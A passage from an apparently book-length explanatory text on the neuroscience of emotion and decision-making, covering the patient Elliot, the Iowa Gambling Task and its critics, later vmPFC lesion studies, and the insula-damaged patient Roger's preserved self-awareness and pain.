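The argument for a link between feeling and judgement begins with a man whom Paul Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985 as EVR, and whom Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error*. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe him as a careful, responsible man who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. The tumour, a meningioma, had grown from the membranes under the front of the brain to the size of a small orange. The surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot lost the vmPFC on both sides, and on the right he also lost the white matter in the core of the frontal lobe, which stopped much of the cortex there from working.

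He went back to work but needed prompting to get ready in the morning. If he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the rest of the day reading one of them carefully, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He collected junk. Against his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His wife divorced him, and he then married a woman his family disapproved of and divorced again. By the time Damasio met him, he was living in a relative's care, and the authorities had refused him disability payments because he seemed able to work.

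The tests available at the time supported the refusal. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language, attention and arithmetic were normal or better. He also did well on tests that people with frontal damage often fail. In one, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. In another, they have to give sensible estimates of things few people know, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. His results on a standard personality questionnaire were not unusual either.

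Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) then tested whether he had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They gave him five tasks:

1. He suggested ways for someone who had broken a spouse's flowerpot to keep the spouse from getting angry.
2. He described what might follow when a bank teller hands a customer too much money.
3. He worked out how a person could reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood.
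4. He looked at cartoons of social situations and picked the most likely outcome of each.
5. He judged moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and explained his reasons.

Elliot did as well as the comparison group on most of these tasks and better on the second. Only a minority of American men reach his level of moral reasoning. But after listing many good solutions to one problem, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

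Damasio concluded that Elliot still had the knowledge he needed and that the problem arose late in the process, when he had to choose. He pointed out that in most of the tasks Elliot had to come up with possibilities rather than choose between them. The tasks also didn't reproduce how real situations develop, with each action provoking a response that calls for another decision. The test results could therefore fit a fault in any of several parts of decision-making.

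Elliot may also have been unusual among patients with vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs describe later experiments in which groups of these patients came up with fewer workable solutions than healthy people, both for imaginary social problems and when looking for a flat. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found that 20 such patients were worse than healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expression. For many patients, some of the difficulty probably begins before they choose between options.

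### From feeling little to deciding badly

Damasio at first thought Elliot was reserved. After many hours of conversation, he noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life with no sign of distress, and that he himself seemed more upset by it than Elliot was. Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel had been showing Elliot pictures of burning houses, people about to drown and bloody accidents. After one session, Elliot said that subjects that used to stir strong feelings in him no longer caused any reaction, pleasant or unpleasant. Damasio summed up his condition as "to know but not to feel".

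Measurements on other patients supported the same conclusion. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, recorded skin conductance responses, the brief changes in sweating that accompany arousal. When patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex looked at emotional pictures, these responses were weaker than in healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain. A loud noise still produced a normal response, so the sweat glands and their nerves must have been working. The damage had instead impaired the patients' ability to respond to the meaning of a scene.

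By 1994 Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's, and all of them made poor decisions and showed little emotion. The idea that the lack of emotion causes the poor decisions has some appeal, because it explains odd details of Elliot's behaviour. If no way of sorting the documents feels better than another, a person could easily spend an afternoon comparing the methods. Damasio suggested that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options.

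Damasio's argument also depends on having ruled out other causes, such as poor attention or working memory. But he ruled them out with the same tests that had found nothing wrong with a man who couldn't run his own life. Those tests could also miss a problem with planning or learning unrelated to emotion.

Later research has found several such problems in patients with vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients have unstable preferences, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may still choose Z over X. The patients are slow to change course when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. When they imagine the future, they think of nearer events than other people do, and they discount delayed rewards more steeply. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, add apathy and a taste for risk to the possible explanations. Any of these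 could help to bankrupt a person. Some may depend on emotion, as Damasio's supporters would argue, but a case report can't establish that, because a single injury produced all the symptoms.

Dunn and colleagues also describe RMB, a patient with damage on the inner side of the left frontal lobe. His emotional responses to pictures were normal, both in what he reported and in his body, but he did badly at the card game that Damasio's group used to test decisions. Dunn and colleagues conclude that emotional signals are neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well at the game, but RMB's case shows only that they aren't sufficient. Showing that they aren't necessary would require a patient who lacks the signals and still chooses well.

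The evidence that these patients feel little is mixed. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported much weaker negative emotions after their injury, and another in which patients responded normally when experimenters tried to change their mood and were generally more negative than other people. Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. They reported much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness than usual, but about as much fatigue and poor sleep. Many patients are also more irritable and more easily frustrated than before their injury. Elliot fits the description of someone who feels little, but in the wider group some emotions seem to fade while anger grows, and too much anger could lead to bad decisions as easily as a lack of fear could.

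### A changed personality and a continuing self

Damasio wrote that in many ways "Elliot was no longer Elliot", much as Gage's friends had said of Gage, and both remarks are about traits. Elliot had been dependable, but after his operation nobody could trust him with a schedule. He still remembered his life flawlessly, including the strange events since the operation, and knew that they had happened to him. When he told Damasio that his feelings had changed, he was comparing his present feelings with those he remembered, and he took both to be his own. Gage likewise recognised his mother and uncle the morning after the accident, and asked who was in charge of his gang. Whether other people would count either man as the same person is a separate question that depends partly on how much weight they give to character.

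Elliot's core self seems to have survived, along with most of his autobiographical self. He kept his memories, but some of the traits that belong to the autobiographical self changed. His case therefore gives little support to the idea that the self requires bodily feeling. It doesn't refute that idea either, because his brainstem and insula still received signals from his body, and his weak reactions to pictures don't show that he had stopped feeling hunger or pain.

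Other patients with damage in this region lose more than Elliot did. Schneider and Koenigs describe some who confabulate, meaning they sincerely believe they remember things that never happened. Confabulation has no obvious connection with emotion, and it affects the autobiographical self more directly than a change of temperament does.

Age at injury also matters. Schneider and Koenigs describe J.P., who was born with damage to both frontal lobes. He had average intelligence, but growing up, he lied constantly, stole cars, got into fights and was expelled from school. In a later study, people with early vmPFC damage were more willing than those injured as adults to approve of violence for selfish ends. Elliot could still explain why stealing is wrong because he had learned it decades before his tumour. The vmPFC, and perhaps the emotional responses it helps produce, may therefore matter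 more while a person is developing a moral character than afterwards.

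## Decision experiments with brain-damaged patients

Damasio's group had no laboratory test that Elliot failed, so they designed a card game to resemble the real-life choices he got wrong. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, and researchers now call it the Iowa Gambling Task.

A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and faces four decks of cards. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck and tries to make as much money as possible. Nobody tells the player that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card over.

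| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in those ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $500 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $500 | One of $250 | +$250 |

On average, each card from A or B costs the player $25, and each card from C or D earns $25. Someone who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose about $2,500, which is more than the loan.

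Bechara and colleagues wanted a card game that nobody could solve by arithmetic. They asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and none could work out the overall gain or loss from each deck. Players have to rely on a rough impression, as people do when they judge a possible business partner.

### Patients who went back to the losing decks

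Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had vmPFC damage and a documented history of bad decisions. The healthy players tried all four decks and often returned to A and B at first, probably because those decks paid more. They then moved gradually to C and D. The patients began the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain did as well as the healthy players, even though several had poor memories, so brain damage in general didn't explain the vmPFC patients' choices.

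Elliot played again a month later, once more the next day, and a fourth time six months after that. He never improved, whereas healthy people who repeated the game did.

The patients might have been too attracted to large wins, or might not have minded losing. The researchers tested these ideas with a reversed game, in which the penalties were immediate and the rewards came later. Patients who didn't mind losing should have done well at it, but the immediate penalties influenced them more than the later rewards did. In the original game, too, they avoided a deck for a few turns after a heavy loss, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients responded to immediate outcomes and neglected later ones, and described this as "myopia" for the future.

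Patients qualified for the experiment only if they had a record of bad decisions as well as vmPFC damage. The experiment showed that the game could detect the kind of trouble Elliot had. It could not show how often vmPFC damage causes that trouble, because the selection rule would have excluded anyone with the same damage who made good decisions.

It also left open why the patients neglected the future. Their thoughts of later losses might have faded before the patients could use them, which would be a failure of working memory. Or the thoughts might have lasted but carried no sense of good or bad, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts.

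### Sweating before a bad card

In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the Iowa group looked for the missing markers by recording skin conductance during the game in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. Both groups sweated slightly after winning or losing money. As the healthy players gained experience, they also began to sweat in the few seconds before they chose a card, and they sweated more before choosing from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

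In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then examined what ten healthy people and six patients knew as they played. They stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked each player to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. By about card 50, the healthy players had a hunch that A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. But before reporting any hunch, the healthy players had begun to favour the good decks and to sweat when they were about to choose from the bad ones. The researchers took this as evidence that an unconscious bias guides people towards good choices before they know which choices are good.

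Three of the patients also worked out which decks were bad and explained why, but they still didn't sweat before choosing from those decks, and they kept choosing from them. The three healthy players who never fully understood the game still chose well. The patients' behaviour is similar to what Elliot described when he said he could list good solutions and still not know what to do. But this part of the evidence comes from three patients playing for pretend money, and a person might know that a deck loses in the long run and still enjoy its $100 cards when nothing real depends on the result.

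### How much the players knew

The claim that people make good choices before they know why depends on how thoroughly the experimenters checked what the players knew. Maia and McClelland (2004) argued in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* that the two broad questions would have missed much of this knowledge, because a player may not remember everything relevant when asked, or may not mention an idea that still seems uncertain.

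Maia and McClelland stopped 20 students at the same points in the game and asked them to rate each deck. The students also estimated how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty, and how large the average penalty was. Finally, they named the deck they would choose if they had to use only one from then on. The researchers used the estimates to calculate what each student should have expected from a deck:

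expected result per card = amount won − (penalty cards in ten ÷ 10) × average penalty

A student who thought deck B paid $100 a card and took back $1,250 on one card in ten would correctly calculate an average loss of $25 a card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25).

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks that had done best for that student so far. Decks A and B are ahead early in the game because of the order of the cards, so a student who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

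Each time play stopped for questions, most of the students could already name one of their two best decks, and they identified good decks more reliably in their answers than in their play. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two clear exceptions, one seemed to be drawing cards at random, and the other gave the wrong figures but explained the choice sensibly in words.

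The detailed questions might have taught the students something about the decks. But another 20 students, who answered the original Iowa questions, played about equally well. They took an average of 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks, compared with 64 for the students asked the detailed questions. From their answers, many of them again seemed to be choosing well on no more than a hunch. The 1997 paper's evidence that people choose well before they have even a hunch was not statistically significant.

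Bechara, Damasio and colleagues in the Iowa group replied in 2005 in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They said their theory had never depended on players not knowing which decks were bad. According to the theory, an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose badly, and asked why these patients didn't sweat if knowing that a deck is bad is what makes people sweat.

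One possible answer is that the vmPFC turns the knowledge that a deck is bad into sweating. Damage to it would then abolish the sweating even if the sweating had never influenced a choice. Patients are also not the only people who fail to act on what they know, since Maia and McClelland's students played worse than one would expect from their answers. The reply protects the theory from the finding about knowledge, but only by giving up much of what made the 1997 result surprising.

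### What the sweating could mean

The sweating may be a cause or a by-product of the choice, but it may also reflect how much is at stake, because decks A and B have both larger wins and larger penalties than decks C and D.

Tomb and colleagues (2002) tested the effect of the stakes by giving the good decks the larger wins and penalties. Players now sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's theory allows for positive markers, so his supporters can say that the sweating encouraged players to choose those decks. But skin conductance measures only arousal. If the same response can either encourage or discourage a choice, a recording of it can't show which it did, or whether the brain used it at all.

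*Sweating the small stuff*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues, pooled experiments that recorded skin conductance during the game. Players with stronger anticipatory responses tended to do better, but the relationship was modest. The same relationship would also appear if players who understood the decks both sweated more and chose better.

Dunn and colleagues list the shortage of causal evidence among the main weaknesses of the case for somatic markers. A more direct test is to give the same game to people with autonomic failure or a spinal injury, although the theory could still use the as-if loop to explain good performance in these patients.

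### Unlearning an early preference

Another possible explanation for the patients' losses is the order of the cards. Decks A and B pay well at first, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and some patients with vmPFC damage are bad at it.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that players met heavy penalties on A and B early, before they could develop a preference for those decks. Patients with vmPFC damage did worse than healthy people with the original order but about as well with the new one. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, did badly with both. The vmPFC patients' success with the new order is hard to explain if they are insensitive to future consequences. A and B still paid more per card and still lost money over time,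 so a person who considered only the next $100 should have done badly with both orders.

The Iowa group accept that some patients have trouble with reversals, mainly those with damage towards the back of the orbitofrontal cortex. But they point out that many others, including Elliot, do very well on the card-sorting test, where the rule also changes. This is a reasonable objection, though the sorting test is easier because the examiner says "right" or "wrong" after every card, whereas deck B keeps paying $100 on nine cards out of ten.

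Bechara and colleagues also argue that a person needs an emotional signal to stop doing something that used to bring rewards, and that this signal is a somatic marker. That would explain why patients failed with the original card order. It less easily explains how the same kind of patient avoided the higher-paying decks when the penalties came early. The argument also makes the theory harder to test, because any difficulty with reversals counts as a loss of markers.

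A mathematical analysis by Julie Stout, which the Iowa group cite, suggests that the patients give too much weight to the latest result. In her model, players keep an estimate of what each deck is worth and move it part of the way towards each new result. Suppose someone values deck B at $100 a card and moves the estimate halfway each time. A card that pays $100 and takes back $1,250 lowers the estimate to −$525. After three more ordinary cards it rises to about $22, so the deck looks profitable again. Someone who gave equal weight to the last ten cards would still value it at −$25.

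In this model, which includes no bodily signals, the patients return to bad decks because old losses soon stop affecting their choices. Damasio could answer that somatic markers keep old losses in mind, since he proposed that these markers strengthen working memory. The model describes the patients' choices well enough but doesn't identify what causes them.

### A game that many people play badly

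A low score doesn't by itself show that a patient lacks emotional signals. *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002) compared patients with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Those with damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex did about as well as healthy people, while those with dorsolateral damage did badly. The Iowa group agree that dorsolateral damage can impair performance, and attribute this to problems with working memory and other cognitive functions. A researcher therefore needs other evidence to tell a patient who can't remember the losses from one who remembers them without reacting emotionally.

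Healthy players also vary a great deal. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on a disease that destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes and often damages judgement early on. In one study, patients who did normally on standard tests still did badly in the later part of the card game. In one case report, the game was the only test that showed a problem, and the patient declined markedly over the following year. But another study found that patients whose general abilities were still good did about as well as healthy people, partly because some of the healthy people played so inconsistently.

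Patients with this dementia don't seem to have a general taste for risk either. In another test, a person earns money with each pump of a balloon on a screen and must decide when to stop before it bursts. The patients pumped fewer times than healthy people, giving up possible winnings to avoid the risk. Their disease affects more of the brain than the vmPFC, so the comparison with Elliot is imperfect. Still, someone who takes too many cards from deck B isn't necessarily reckless in other situations.

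### Choices with the odds stated

In *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, Leland and Grafman (2003) gave 17 men with vmPFC damage and 27 healthy people written choices that stated the odds and amounts, so they didn't need to learn them from experience. One choice was between a 45% chance of $2,000 and a 90% chance of $1,000. Both are worth $900 on average, so picking the $2,000 option shows a preference for risk.

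Leland and Grafman interpreted Damasio as saying that markers hold back a natural attraction to risk and immediate reward, so they expected the patients to take more risks if he was right. Over nine questions, the typical patient chose the riskier option four times and the typical healthy person five times. The groups also did not differ reliably in their willingness to wait for money or in how they played simple games against an opponent. They classified their patients by the location of the damage, so the sample avoided the bias in the first Iowa experiment. But the study had only 17 patients and used imaginary money, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

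The patients may therefore have more trouble gathering and using experience than weighing risks laid out for them. Paul Eslinger and Damasio suggested something similar in 1985, in a passage that Linquist and Bartol think later work neglected. A laboratory problem is presented in words, with all the facts together, but in life the facts come at different times and through different senses, so a patient may never put them together and start reasoning. On that view, Elliot could have handled his disastrous business deal well if it had been presented to him as an exam question.

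The philosopher Philip Gerrans (2007) attributes the patients' poor choices to a loss of mental time travel, the ability to draw on past experiences and to rehearse future ones in imagination. A patient might know that deck B loses money but be unable to imagine turning over the next $1,250 penalty. This fits the finding that patients with vmPFC damage think of nearer events than other people do when they imagine the future. His account would also explain how they can do well on printed questions, which require less imagination. But for most people, imagining a loss probably includes some bodily reaction to it. An experiment showing only that patients imagine the future poorly would therefore not reveal whether the poor imagination or the missing reaction caused their poor choices.

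### An investment game that rewarded indifference to losses

If emotion guides choices, losing it should help in situations where it leads people to choose badly. Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, tested this in 2005 with 15 patients who had damage to areas involved in emotion: the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the insula and neighbouring cortex that maps the body. The researchers compared them with 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere.

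Each person received $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss, which returned $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. An invested dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time could expect to finish with $25 and had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

The patients with damage to emotion areas invested in about 84% of rounds and ended with an average of $25.70, compared with about 58% and $22.80 for the healthy people. The gap was widest after a lost toss, when the patients still invested 85% of the time and the healthy people only 41%. A lost toss has no effect on the next one, so the healthy people were turning down a good bet because of a recent loss.

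This experiment supports the idea that emotion influences decisions, but rules out the claim that people always need normal emotion to decide well. The Iowa group make the same point in their 2005 reply, where they ask when emotions help and when they interfere. The result doesn't show that the influence comes from the body, because the damage could have changed how the patients valued a loss without involving bodily responses.

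It also fits poorly with the analysis of the card game. If patients with vmPFC damage give too much weight to the latest result, a lost toss should have discouraged them more than it discouraged healthy people. The patient groups differed, since Shiv's included people with damage to the amygdala or insula, and losing $1 is milder than losing $1,250, even in play money. But the difference in results is a reason to doubt that any single habit of choice explains these patients' decisions.

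### Impatience, influence and helping others

Many early experiments tested fewer than ten patients with vmPFC damage. More recent studies have larger groups and can compare damage in different parts of the region.

Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, tested 33 patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner part of the frontal lobes that includes the vmPFC. They also tested 17 patients with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people. Everyone chose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. The researchers described impatience with a standard formula:

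present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A person with a k of 0.02 per day treats £100 in 50 days as worth £50 today, while someone with a k of 0.06 treats it as worth £25.

The patients with medial prefrontal damage were more impatient than the healthy people, but so were the patients with damage elsewhere, and the two patient groups didn't differ. Within the medial prefrontal group, the researchers found no link between impatience and the location of the damage at their planned standard of evidence. A looser, exploratory analysis did link impatience to damage in small parts of the vmPFC and in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward. The evidence that vmPFC damage in particular makes people impatient is therefore weaker than one might expect.

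The participants then learned the preferences of two other people, one more impulsive than themselves and one more patient. Both were computer simulations, though the participants didn't know it. When the participants chose for themselves again, those with medial prefrontal damage had moved further towards the impulsive person's preferences than the healthy people. Su and colleagues traced this to damage higher up, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, rather than the vmPFC. A tendency to follow impulsive people could help explain why a patient goes into business with the wrong partner, but in Elliot's case it would have to come from his damage outside the vmPFC.

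Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) studied how people learn to benefit someone else. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, 28 patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) damage, 21 patients with other brain damage and 124 healthy people repeatedly chose between two symbols. One symbol earned points 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In some rounds the points became money for the player, in others money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing.

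When the money went to the stranger, the patients with vmPFC damage chose the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did better when nobody benefited, so they could still learn which symbol was better. Both comparison groups did better for themselves than for nobody, but these patients did not. The damage seems to have disrupted how a reward's recipient affects learning. Gueguen and colleagues linked the difficulty in learning for others most clearly to a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Most of these patients had suffered bleeding around the brain, and their lesions averaged less than three cubic centimetres, so they had lost far less tissue than Elliot.

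A person may fail to help because they don't want to understand someone else's feelings or because they can't. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) investigated willingness in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* They repeatedly asked 13 patients with vmPFC damage to choose between two decks before showing them a picture of a refugee child. With one deck, the patients were instructed to concentrate on what the child was feeling, and with the other, to describe the child's appearance. They chose the feeling deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37% for healthy people.

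The researchers had expected the patients to avoid empathy, but they found no sign of avoidance in this task or in a second one about imagining another person's reaction. With so few patients, they could have detected only a fairly large difference. They also didn't test how accurately these patients understood other people. In the earlier research that Scheffer and colleagues review, patients with vmPFC damage often misread fear and disgust in faces and showed weaker bodily arousal at pictures of people in pain. In one of those experiments, participants overheard someone describing a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they divided money. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients did not. A patient with this kind of damage might be willing to sympathise and still not be moved to help.

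Damasio would predict the weaker arousal at other people's pain, but again no one has shown that it causes the change in behaviour it accompanies. The three recent studies can't show whether it does, because they measured choices and ratings. They strengthen the evidence that damage in and around the vmPFC changes how people learn and choose, although the change depends on the task and on exactly which tissue is missing. Dunn and colleagues similarly found that the older research gave reasonable support for the brain regions in Damasio's theory but much less for the role of the body.

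## Tests of feeling and self-awareness after damage to the brain's feeling areas

If bodily feeling makes the self, destroying the brain areas that produce that feeling should destroy the self, or at least damage it badly. For years the insula was the leading candidate for such an area. Craig (2009) argued in *How do you feel — now?* that the front part of the insula builds on signals from the body, that this may explain its involvement in all subjective feelings, and that researchers should consider it a possible basis of awareness. Others proposed similar roles for the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex, largely because both are active in brain scans when people think about themselves.

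A man known as Roger, the patient whom Philippi and colleagues examined, caught herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that kills brain tissue, in 1980, when he was 28. It destroyed most of all three feeling areas: about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, and all of the medial prefrontal cortex on the right and part of it on the left. He also lost the amygdala and hippocampus on both sides. He can't form lasting new memories, his memory of the ten years before the illness is patchy, and he can't smell or taste. Yet his intelligence is normal, and most people who meet him notice nothing wrong. Going by earlier research, Roger "should be a zombie", a member of the research team said in the University of Iowa's *New study points to a complex, diffuse patchwork of brain pathways*.

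### Roger's recognition and knowledge of himself

Philippi and colleagues began with a test that psychologists also use on infants and apes. While Roger was counting circles in a drawing, an experimenter pretended to brush something off his nose and left a smudge of black eye shadow on it. Fifteen minutes later, when his amnesia would have erased any memory of this, Roger sat down in front of a mirror. He wiped off the smudge, wondered aloud how it had got there, and then fixed his hair.

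He then looked at 32 photographs, half of which included him at ages from 5 to 55. Some of the others showed people who looked a lot like him. He got every one right, and did so again the next day, even though many of the pictures dated from years he can't remember. When the researchers cropped the same pictures to leave only the faces, without hair or clothes, he recognised himself in only 8 of 16, though he never mistook anyone else for himself. The damage to his temporal lobes may explain the errors, since it can make faces harder to recognise. He also failed to recognise two of eight pictures of relatives' faces, both of his sister.

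Two further tests dealt with the sense of being the one who acts. People usually find their own touch less ticklish than someone else's, probably because the brain predicts the effects of its own movements. Roger also rated the experimenter's tickling as stronger than his own on every part of the body except his knees, which weren't ticklish, and he laughed only when the experimenter tickled him. In the other test, he used a mouse to drag a blue box across a screen while the computer secretly took over part of the time. Over 50 trials, his ratings of his control matched changes in his actual control and stayed within the normal range throughout. Scanning studies had linked this sense of control to the insula in particular.

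Roger also has a definite idea of what he is like. From a list of 270 adjectives, he rated 38% of the flattering ones and none of the unflattering ones as very much like him, which is typical of men his age. He filled in a personality questionnaire twice, a year apart, and his answers were slightly more consistent than those of healthy people. In a two-hour interview he described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory". He didn't think that the self depends on the body, because a person can lose parts of the body and remain the same, but he said he would lose his sense of self if he lost "the brain".

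That answer is Roger's opinion and has no special authority, but the tests are good evidence that his core self survived. They are weaker evidence of what it feels like to be him. Someone could pick himself out of a photograph using only sight and memory, with hardly any feeling of his body. The tickling and moving-box tests are better evidence of this feeling, but they test only whether he can tell his own actions from other people's.

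### Self-knowledge after frontal damage

Roger's description of himself is stable partly because it is out of date. He calls himself introverted, but his mother, his sister and researchers who have known him for two decades find him outgoing. His family says he was reserved before the illness and became sociable afterwards, so he seems to be describing himself as he remembers being before it. He also hasn't learned that he can't smell. When he sniffed a lemon blindfolded, he noticed nothing, but once the blindfold was off he said that he could smell it perfectly well and that "sight makes things easier".

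Losing the hippocampus would be enough to stop him from updating his picture of himself, but the frontal damage may have contributed. Most people remember a word such as "stubborn" better after considering whether it describes them than after considering whether it describes someone else. In *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect*, Philippi, Duff and colleagues found that patients with medial prefrontal damage had lost this advantage. They took this as a sign that the region is important for how the brain represents the self.

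The finding supports a narrower conclusion. A person can stop giving information about himself priority in memory and still know who he is. Over many years the loss might leave him with a vague or outdated picture of himself, as seems to have happened to Roger. But Elliot, who had lost the vmPFC but kept his memory, noticed and reported that his feelings had changed, so damage there evidently doesn't prevent someone from learning new things about himself.

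Damage elsewhere can disrupt a different part of the self. *Human self and Neurosurgery*, a review by Al Awadhi, Kiss-Bodolay and colleagues (2025), describes patients who insist that one of their own limbs isn't theirs, usually after damage to several areas, including the insula. Such a patient can still have no doubt that he is the one denying the limb is his. The review also describes a test in which people hear a blend of their own voice and a stranger's and say which it resembles more. About 18% of a group of patients with brain tumours or epilepsy had trouble recognising their own voice in particular, and neither the side of the damage nor results on other tests predicted which patients would have this problem. These findings fit Roger's mixture of intact and missing abilities better than they fit a theory that gives the self one location.

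### Heartbeat and pain with very little insula

Roger might have kept his self because he had also kept his bodily feelings. Sahib Khalsa, David Rudrauf and others at the University of Iowa tested whether he could still feel his heartbeat (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals second pathway to feeling your heartbeat*, 2009). They injected Roger and 11 healthy men of similar age with a drug resembling adrenaline, which raised their heart rates by about 25 beats a minute. Each man turned a dial to show how strongly he felt his heart beating. Like the others, Roger felt his heartbeat, and he felt it more strongly as the dose increased, but after a delay.

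The researchers suspected that Roger was feeling his heart thump against his chest wall. They numbed the patch of skin where each man felt the beat most strongly and repeated the injections. Roger's heart sped up as before, but this time he felt nothing. Numbing the skin made no difference to the healthy men. People normally appear to have two routes for feeling a pounding heart. One starts in the skin and probably leads to the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch and is intact in Roger. The other carries signals from deep inside the chest and needs the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex.

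Insula damage can therefore take away some bodily feeling, even though Roger's ordinary reports of his heartbeat would not have revealed the loss. *Disentangling interoception* describes a patient who sensed her heartbeat poorly after a stroke in the insula, and another, whose stroke had damaged only the nearby connections, who had no such trouble. The findings are compatible if the skin provides a cruder signal that is useful mainly when the heart beats hard.

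The result for pain was more surprising, because many scanning studies had found activity in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex when people were in pain, and researchers had come to regard these areas as the source of its unpleasantness. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, put Roger's hand in water at 0 °C on four separate days, behind a curtain so that he couldn't see it, and asked him to keep it there for as long as he could bear. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His ratings reached 10 out of 10 on three days, and on the other he pulled his hand out at 8.7. He shouted, his heart sped up and he sweated more. In lukewarm water he reported no pain and made jokes.

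The healthy men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55, so the comparison doesn't prove that he is unusually sensitive. But it makes the idea that he feels pain without minding it very hard to believe. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing areas normally help to limit pain.

Other patients do feel pain without minding it, a condition called pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, many with damage to the insula and the cortex around it. Six of the best-known patients had each had a stroke on one side of the brain, and their doctors examined them soon afterwards. Roger has lost far more of the insula than they had, so damage to the neighbouring tissue may have caused their indifference to pain. Alternatively, Roger's brain may have adapted in the 27 or so years between his illness and the pain tests.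 Feinstein and colleagues think this likely, because an animal indifferent to pain would soon come to harm.

Recovery is a less convincing explanation for Roger's sense of self. People who looked after him in the first two weeks recalled that his basic self-awareness already seemed intact, although nobody tested it at the time. Philippi and colleagues add that if other regions did take over, the lost ones can't have been strictly necessary.

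Critics have objected that Roger still has some insula. About 22% of his left insula remains, mostly in a small island near the front, and none of his right. Nearly all of this tissue looks abnormal on scans. Activity in the island didn't rise and fall with activity in the regions that a healthy insula works with, although the researchers had to estimate this from scans made while he tapped his fingers and watched a flickering pattern. The heartbeat experiment is better evidence, because Roger stopped feeling his heart after the researchers numbed his skin, and he should have gone on feeling it if the island were doing the insula's usual work.

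*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013), by Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel, describes another patient, who had no such remnant. The same infection had destroyed his insula on both sides, and he still had feelings. With two such patients, the claim that all feeling depends on the insula looks untenable. The idea that a self requires bodily feeling is much easier to defend, because Roger, who has a self without an insula, still felt tickling, pain and, most of the time, his own heartbeat.

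### Panic without an amygdala

The amygdala is similarly associated with fear. A woman known as SM lost both of hers to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition, and had felt no terror since adolescence. Snakes and horror films didn't frighten her, nor did a man who held her up at knifepoint.

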